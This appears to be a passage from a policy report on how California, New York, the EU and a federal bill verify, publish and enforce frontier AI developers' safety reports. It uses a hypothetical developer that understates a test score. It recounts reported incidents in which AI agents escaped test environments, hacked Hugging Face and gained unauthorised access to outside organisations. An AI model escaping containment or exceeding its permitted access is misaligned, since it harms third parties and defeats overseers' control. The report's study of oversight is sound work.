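Accounts differ on how many companies received which questions. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv gave that figure only for questions about copyright. Both accounts may be roughly right if, as Mätzler describes, the Office added questions for the providers of the riskiest models.

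The Commission's copyright requests are an example of a completeness check. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission wrote to companies that had not published one or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

The safety questions followed two serious incidents. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (news agency AFP, cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

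On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which describes the Euronews report, the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

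OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies" (quoted in Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. In about two months the Commission had moved from voluntary documents to questions the companies had to answer, but it had not announced an evaluation of either company's models.

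Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts questioned in October whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption is broad, the AI Office can examine Developer A's model A-4, including its weights, but may have no right to see the more capable A-5 until the developer decides to sell it.

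### What California can verify

California can verify that a quarterly summary arrived, that a framework is on the developer's website, and that the developer published a transparency report by the day it released the model. It can compare these documents with one another, with incident reports, and with what employees report. It can also test any model sold to the public, as a customer could.

SB 53 does not give the state the right to test A-5, inspect the test logs or send in an auditor. The Office of Emergency Services therefore cannot check for itself whether A-5 completed four tasks or seven.

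The attorney general is in a better position. California's Government Code gives that office a general power to subpoena records when it investigates possible breaches of state law, and in a lawsuit it could also obtain documents from A through the court. But lawyers tend to use these powers once they suspect something, and a tidy summary gives them no reason for suspicion. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

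### Outside auditors in Illinois and Congress

Starting in 2028, Illinois will have private auditors check developers' compliance every year, so someone other than the developer will examine it even if the state employs few AI specialists.

The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would let the licensed assessors of the biggest companies see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. With that access, an assessor could take an afternoon to compare A's summary with the logs and find the seven completed tasks.

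If the assessor determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours would start only when the assessor reached that conclusion, so it could delay the referral indefinitely by continuing to deliberate, without missing the deadline.

The government would depend heavily on these assessors. Under the proposal, a new Commerce official could make rules, receive reports and license assessors, but the summary mentions no power to demand a developer's documents. If an assessor missed the false figure, or saw it and didn't report it, the department would be in much the same position as California.

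The July bill would also have barred states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, and the sponsor's summary named the Illinois law as a target. The later revision would leave stronger state laws in place, so Illinois could keep its audits.

### When the audited company pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would hire its own assessor, much as companies hire their financial auditors. An assessor who reports bad news may lose the client, and there would be few others. If five companies were large enough to need an assessor, losing one would mean losing a fifth of all possible clients. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether assessors remained independent of the industry, but developers would still pay them.

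Good evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Plants with high pollution potential already had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, and plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

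In the other group, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

The ordinary audits were almost worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

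Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully where the plant was not paying them, so lack of skill does not explain the false readings. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial did not measure how much each one contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because a levy like the one New York charges to fund its AI office could pay for auditors. Random assignment would be harder because there are only a handful of developers and few qualified assessors, some of whom may already work for a developer's rival. A regulator could still pick the assessor from a list of licensed firms, as the Commission can with its experts.

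Repeating a measurement is a less reliable check on an AI developer's report than on the pollution reports in Gujarat. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney under the same conditions should get similar readings, and the legal limit is in the same units. No agreed instrument exists for measuring a model's risk. A model's score on a cyberattack test can depend on the instructions it gets, the software it can use, the number of attempts, and how much computing power the tester will pay for.

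The same model can also get different scores on the same test by chance. Suppose A-5 has an even chance of completing each of the ten tasks, independently of the others. It will then score 4 or lower, below A's threshold of 5, in 38% of runs. If A runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the probability that it reports 4 or lower rises to 76%. If a second team ran the test and A-5 scored 6, that team could not conclude that the first had lied.

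A second auditor would still see from the logs that A had run the test three times. The auditor can also check whether A tested the version it named, whether it skipped a required test, and whether it finished a correction by the promised date. The answers are a matter of record, so two honest auditors should agree on them. Random re-checks would therefore suit an audit of whether A followed its own framework. They could also cover test scores if the regulator fixed the model version, the instructions and the computing budget in advance, and required enough tasks to reduce the effect of luck.

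They would work much less well for the top-tier assessment in the FRONTIER Act, which asks whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could disagree about that after reading the same records, so a paid assessor could favour the client without writing anything provably false. The qualifications for the job are also unsettled, and the European Commission has organised a workshop to develop independence and qualification requirements for the outside evaluators that developers use under the Code.

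### Employees as a check on reports

An engineer who has seen the results table can tell a regulator exactly which log to request. In other industries, employees have exposed much wrongdoing that auditors and regulators missed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. These figures leave out frauds that were never discovered.

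SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer on another team who comes across A-5's real score might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports from the covered employees.

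According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An employee who sends a tip may be mistaken or have a grudge, but the AI Office can check the tip by formally requesting the log. California's Office of Emergency Services would have to pass the same tip to the attorney general or ask A to answer voluntarily.

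The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave employees no protection, although the Great American AI Act, the longer draft it grew from, had included some. The bill let members of the public report incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department. An engineer at Developer A could have used that channel to report that A-5 had escaped a test environment. If A had identified the engineer and fired them the next day, it would not have violated the bill.

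## Publishing reports and naming developers that fail

Suppose New York's AI office learns that A-5 completed seven cyberattack tasks, but Developer A reported four in its June summary. The office could release the summary in full, release a copy with the sensitive parts blacked out, count the case in a yearly total that names nobody, or announce that A filed a false report while keeping the report confidential. The law treats these options very differently, although people call all of them "publication".

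| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Confidential as far as needed to protect trade secrets, security and investigations | Goes to government only |
| Redacted version | Only of documents the developer must publish anyway | Same | Summary of the Model Report, under the Code of Practice | Developer publishes the redacted audit report |
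| Anonymous totals | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | No yearly duty | None in the sponsor's summary |
| Naming a violator | Attorney general, by suing | Attorney general, by suing | Commission | Federal and participating state attorneys general, by suing |

Because of the exemption in the two states, a journalist has no right to see A's quarterly summary. The exemption alone does not forbid officials to release a document, but both states also impose a duty to guard the internal-use summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and neither state's statute provides for a redacted public copy.

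Developers make their own redactions to the documents they publish themselves, such as frameworks and transparency reports. They may remove what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An attorney general who obtains the original can therefore check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or just something embarrassing.

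Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential business information, and the general right of access to EU documents has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. Under the Code of Practice, signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

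The July version of the FRONTIER Act would send the redacted audit report to more readers. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists the Commerce Department, the US attorney general and every state attorney general who opts in.

Neither state expressly authorizes the office that receives reports to announce that a developer has broken the reporting rules. New York comes close for failure to file a disclosure statement, because its office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed one. If a well-known company is missing from the list in January 2027, anyone can ask why. The office may also consider regulations with new publication requirements, including for information about what happened after an incident.

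### What has appeared so far

No anonymous total has come out yet. California's first is due on 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the public register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, showed none filed. The announcement that opened New York's registration portal named no covered company and reported no incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on a small AI news site.

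Neither statute requires the office to publish its yearly report. California's report goes to the legislature and the governor, and New York's goes to the governor and legislative leaders. Both will probably become public anyway, because California's register has a column for a link to each report, and New York's exemption for developers' filings doesn't cover what the office writes.

Readers could easily misunderstand California's first incident total. Most incidents count only if somebody is hurt, so the total for 2026 could be zero even if dozens of models had escaped their test environments.

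In February 2026 the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had the power to settle the question, but his office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

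By the autumn the office was saying much more in public. Bonta announced a formal investigation into the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and then a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

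The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, and press accounts mention no claim under SB 53, but it centers on an alleged gap between what OpenAI told officials and what it told the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If the figures are right, the public learned of about 50 incidents from the lawsuit and would not have learned of them through any reporting statute.

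### Evidence that naming deters

The best evidence on naming comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American factories and building sites, began issuing press releases about employers with large fines. Its regional offices issued a release if the penalty reached a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

The economist Matthew Johnson used that rule in *Regulation by Shaming* (*American Economic Review*, 2020) to study the effect of publicity. Workplaces with fines just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally dangerous, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise those above it. Johnson therefore compared what happened afterwards at workplaces near each group. Inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of a publicised offender than at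 those near an offender just under the cut-off. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

OSHA had fined the employers on both sides of the cut-off, so these results measure the effect of adding publicity to a fine and don't show that publicity would work alone.

Much of this may not carry over to AI. The comparison with inspections depends on how many other employers hear the news. A press release about one metalworking shop can deter dozens of others, but if there are five large frontier developers, naming one can deter only four. A regulator could also inspect all five, whereas OSHA could never inspect all of the millions of workplaces it covers.

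Frontier developers are also well known, whereas few people outside the trade would have heard of a typical employer named in an OSHA press release. OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, and newspapers had covered it for almost four months when Bonta sued. A press release repeating widely reported news would probably deter very little.

Reporting failures are an exception, because journalists cannot see whether A's September summary reached Sacramento or whether its June summary gave the right score. An official announcement of a failure would be news to A's business customers and to its engineers, who could easily find work with a competitor. Johnson found signs that other workplaces improved partly because employers feared how their workers would react. So naming developers may well deter missing and false reports better than it deters accidents that make headlines anyway,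 though nobody has tested this on AI developers.

OSHA's fixed rule also makes it harder for a company to complain that it was singled out, because everyone knew the rule beforehand. This advantage matters more when there are few companies. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. To make that complaint harder, an office could announce that it will name every developer whose quarterly summary is more than 30 days late.

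Accusing a developer of lying requires more care than accusing it of filing late. If the office wrongly announces that A lied, a retraction a month later won't bring back the customers who left, so A should first see the evidence and have a chance to answer. New York already requires notice and a hearing before its office can fine anyone over registration.

### The case for secrecy

Some details in a good report would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. A public report that described the vulnerability before engineers had fixed it would show other attackers how to exploit it. A precise account of how a model got past its monitoring might help someone get another model to do the same.

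California's legislature justified the exemption with a formal finding in SB 53 that the reports may hold information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The legislature did not rely on trade secrets in that finding, although officials must weigh them before passing an incident report on.

Trade secrets are still a concern. The detailed version of A's June summary reveals that A has an unreleased model, how well the model hacks, and that it can now start training runs. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would pay for that information.

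Publishing reports may also make them less candid, because developers will write less if they expect their reports to appear in the newspaper. Aviation has the best-known example of a system built to address this problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

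The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA's analysts run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. They read each report, call the reporter if they need to, and then remove details that could identify anyone. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, and it waives some penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

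The volume of reports shows that people will report their own errors to government on a large scale under the right conditions. Pilots also get the waiver, though, so it's unclear how much of that reporting is due to confidentiality.

The system differs from SB 53 in more important ways. Its reports are voluntary and come from individuals, whereas SB 53's quarterly summaries are compulsory and come from companies. A developer cannot lawfully respond to publicity by filing nothing, but it can write less. California's law is worded loosely enough to allow a vague summary, and the prospect of publication would push A towards writing one. To get the facts, a regulator has to either keep them confidential or require developers to report them.

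NASA's system also publishes many of its reports in an open database, with the identities removed, so that pilots can learn from each other's mistakes. AI developers would benefit from a similar database, but removing names would protect them much less, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only five developers. For example, anyone who reads that "a developer's agents broke into a platform that hosts AI models" knows which developer it was.

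### Publishing the finding without the report

Most of these objections apply to the raw report. They have much less force against a short public finding about it. New York's attorney general could announce:

> Developer A's risk summary for April to June 2027 understated the result of a required safety test. The true result called for stronger controls. A has since filed a correction.

A competitor would learn from this that A has a model above one of its own thresholds, which is of some value, but not how A-5 attacks a network or what A uses it for. Customers would learn that A gave a regulator a false number, and the other developers would learn that the regulator noticed.

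A finding of this kind could also cover contradictions between a developer's public and confidential documents. Writing about the RAISE Act, the law firm Cooley (2026) distinguishes the public framework and system card from the summaries and incident reports that only the regulator can read. A developer can mislead the public or the regulator. If A's system card describes its monitoring of internal models as reliable but its confidential summary lists three failures, the office could report that the public statement was misleading without publishing the summary.

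A sensible naming rule would exempt prompt voluntary corrections, just as some regulators reduce fines for companies that report themselves. If developer A discovers the wrong score itself and corrects it within a week, naming it would discourage other developers from correcting their own errors. OSHA's practice is no guide on this point, because its inspectors found the violations themselves.

Published totals could be more useful than the statutes require and still reveal almost nothing confidential. An office could publish how many summaries were due, how many arrived late, how many lacked a test result, and how many it checked against other records. Those numbers would cover the regulator's work as well as the industry's. If California received 20 summaries in a year and checked none, legislators ought to know. SB 53 requires totals only for the incident reports that the office has reviewed,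 and it separately requires the attorney general to report each year on employees' reports. New York's office has more freedom because it may include in its annual report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

### Sharing reports between governments

A regulator can also share a report with other officials without publishing it. More experts can then spot a false figure, and the developer's rivals still see nothing. The need for this is clearest with internal models. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of a research model OpenAI had never released, and the company had switched off some safeguards for the test.

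New York has the broader power to share reports. Its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", including those outside New York. California's provision covers incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries, and the recipients it lists are the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". New York therefore has an express power to send the confidential account of A-5 to the federal government, which California lacks.

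Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The platform suits New York because the state's new AI office sits inside its financial regulator, and Narayan argues that the plan needs no new legislation. California would gain little from the summaries, since it receives its own, but it could learn of an incident after three days instead of fifteen. States without a frontier AI law would gain much more. But the platform is for bank supervisors, so it would have to admit the people who act on AI reports. In California, those people work in emergency management and for the attorney general.

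Records law could be a harder problem. New York's exemption still applies under New York law after the office shares a report, but it doesn't control how another state answers a request under its own records law. Before New York sends A's summary to a second state, somebody has to check that the second state can keep it confidential. Otherwise a journalist could get the summary there even though New York would refuse to release it.

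Federal reporting could also reduce the information California receives. A developer that follows a federal standard for incident reports instead of New York's must send that state a copy at the same time. California has no such requirement, so if it accepted a federal standard, it might depend on the federal government to forward the reports.

Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. That would help after an event like the theft of A-4's weights, which A must report to the AI Office but not to either American state.

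### How far free-speech law limits compelled reports

Companies can challenge a duty to report under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are lenient when a law requires a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, but much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. A law that compels opinions usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

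The leading recent case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court decided in September 2024. A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, describe how they enforced their policies, and count the posts they had acted on. The attorney general would publish the reports. A lower court had treated the reports as factual disclosures and let the law stand.

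The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that a company takes a position on a contested political question when it explains what it counts as hate speech, and that California was forcing companies to do so in the state's own categories. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting provisions would probably fail because they required more than was needed to make moderation policies transparent. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

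A developer could argue that a risk assessment is an opinion too. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is politically contested, and SB 53 makes A describe its models in terms of "catastrophic risk", the state's category. Keeping the assessments confidential would not necessarily protect the law from this challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided three weeks before the *X Corp.* ruling, the same court considered a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments were confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional.

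Despite this argument, a court could well uphold the duty, even under the strict test. Both laws concerned what companies thought about other people's lawful speech, while a summary of A-5's hacking tests concerns what A's own product can do, which is closer to a car maker's crash-test results. The government's interest is also stronger here, because the statute aims to prevent catastrophes.

The answer is stronger for facts, such as "A-5 completed 4 of 10 tasks", than for judgements, such as "The risk remained acceptable", because a law that compelled A to make a judgement would be easier to attack. If a legislature listed the required facts, the reports would be easier to check than those under SB 53, and the law would be easier to defend in court.

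These cases also don't limit naming developers, because an attorney general who announces that A filed late is speaking for the government and isn't compelling A to say anything.

So far no developer appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (January 2026) predicted that the federal government's AI Litigation Task Force would challenge state laws like New York's, possibly on the ground that they compel companies to disclose safety protocols and testing procedures.

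The closest test involves a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to speak and to give up trade secrets. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj considers the case worth following because the same arguments could be used against other AI transparency laws. Sokhansanj also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without suing. The American Bazaar reported that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That ruling is preliminary, but a confidential summary of test results requires a developer to give up much less than the public disclosure required by AB 2013.

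## Ordering a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

After the theft of A-4's weights in May 2027, Developer A tells its regulators that by 31 August it will install a new security control that stops any employee from copying a model's weights without a second person's approval. A includes the control in the stricter framework it publishes in July. In its September summary, A admits that it never installed the control. The summary is accurate and needs no correction, but the weights are as easy to steal as they were in May.

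A regulator that wants a developer to act needs a remedial order, which is a binding instruction. An order to correct a report makes the developer file a missing summary or replace a false figure, which costs little even if the regulator is wrong. An order to correct a safety practice, such as by installing a two-person control, requires the regulator to know what an adequate control looks like. An order to restrict a model can limit who uses it, suspend it or take it off the market. A mistaken restriction could cost the developer billions of dollars and cut off customers who depend on the model.

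### Who can give orders now

| Body | Correct a report | Correct a safety practice | Restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | No express power | No express power | No express power |
| New York's AI office (DIGIT) | Can penalise registration failures | No express power | No express power |
| Attorneys general of both states | By asking a court | By asking a court | By asking a court |
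| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| US Commerce Department | No | No | Indirectly, through export controls |

In California, the office that reads A's summary cannot order A to act on it. SB 53 doesn't mention court orders to fix a practice, and its penalty clause provides only for fines. The attorney general therefore has to rely on an older statute, California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop an unlawful business practice. Courts have long allowed plaintiffs to use it against breaches of other statutes. The attorney general could argue that A breaks the law every day it ignores its own framework. A could reply that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy for that breach. No court has decided the question, but Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI already seeks court-ordered changes under the Unfair Competition Law.

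The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped the ban. The state's attorney general can still use a general statute, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, to ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Repeated false summaries would probably qualify, but a single missing control might not. The state's disclosure-statement rule can't be used to force a developer to fix or withdraw a dangerous model, because the developer can comply by filing the required paperwork.

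The federal government has no compliance reports to act on, but it has already forced two models off the market. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order stated that it was not intended to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Anthropic could apparently comply only by shutting off access for everyone. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

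The episode also influenced other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. A developer in this position has no published standard to meet, and the government has no deadline for its decision.

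### The European route

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission order changes. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding that they broke the law. A binding commitment is likely to be faster than a contested order, but a vague one such as "A will strengthen its security" would be nearly worthless. The Commission could enforce a more specific commitment, such as "A will require two people to approve every copy of A-4's weights from 1 November,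 and an outside engineer will test this".

If the dialogue fails, or the Commission skips it, the Commission can require the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act. It can require measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a model from reaching new customers, while recall also takes it away from customers who already have it. Recall is feasible if the model runs on the developer's servers but nearly impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

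Read literally, the power to order compliance covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with technical documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess systemic risk, report serious incidents and protect a model's weights. To make A install its missing control, the Commission might therefore have to evaluate A-4 first. It could instead use its power to restrict the model, which requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court might read the power to order compliance more broadly, because it would be odd if the Commission could order a recall more easily than the installation of a missing control.

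Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights set out in the EU's general law on product safety checks. The Commission must give the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. Before acting, it must allow the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The measure stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

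The Commission had not used any of these powers by early December 2026, when it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its questions. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests it will open cases quickly but finish them slowly. According to Christoph, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months after the law's main duties took effect in 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

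### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act sets out a stop order in much more detail. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe is years away, so the Secretary might be able to act much earlier than "imminent" suggests.

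The Secretary would normally begin by notifying the developer of the problem and giving it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary could issue a provisional order at once, explain in writing why there was no time, and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

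The developer would then have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the application to hold it and decide. The government would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill doesn't define "adequate". The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer, so the developer would be appealing to the department that issued the order.

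A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest, and the Secretary could not follow it with another provisional order on the same facts. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, with a full written finding and the reasons for it. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding.

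Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Developer A on 15 October 2027. The developer has until 25 October to ask for a hearing. If it asks on that day, the decision is due by 24 November, and the provisional order lapses on 29 November unless a final order replaces it. A final order issued on 29 November would run until 27 February 2028.

Courts could not review the provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional claims. A developer might therefore have to keep a model switched off for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would then hear the case on an expedited schedule, but could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that standard ask whether the agency reasoned properly, and they usually defer to the agency on technical questions.

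The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts particular users, purposes or means of access, or that allows a model to run only with specified safeguards. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions were met or the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs, so A could not avoid the order by renaming A-5 or training a close copy.

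For ordinary breaches of the reporting and framework rules, the bill's summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists daily civil penalties but no power for the department to order a fix. For the largest developers, an outside assessor would also recommend corrections.

Representative Trahan's later revision keeps the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, and would still let California use SB 53. Even the July version preserved laws that apply to businesses generally, so under either version, California could probably have continued a suit for unfair competition or public nuisance.

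### What would trigger an order in other proposals

Several other proposals would let the government or a court stop a model. None is law.

| Proposal | What would trigger an order | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | An outside assessor finds a model too dangerous to release | A court, if an attorney general asks |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, July) | An AI system could cause catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security |
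| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | The Commerce Department proves its case for blocking a model | A federal court |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A model seems unacceptably dangerous or, in an emergency, poses a serious and immediate danger | Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR Act (bill, December) | None needed, because release requires approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department |

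The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* praised the Great American AI Act's power to seek a court order for making the bill enforceable. By July, the draft had become the FRONTIER Act, and its sponsors had moved the first decision from a judge to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month, would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Without that ability, a developer could not comply with an order to stop a model.

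Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This emergency power would take effect almost at once, well before most of the draft's other measures, so at first the Secretary could stop a model altogether but would lack most of the milder tools.

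Usually, as under the FRONTIER Act, a model keeps running until the government acts, so a slow regulator leaves the public at risk. The MONITOR Act reverses this by requiring approval first, which means that a slow regulator delays the developer's release. A deadline can shift the risk back to the public if the developer may proceed once it passes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticised a framework in which a federal centre would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Such a check depends on the centre having enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

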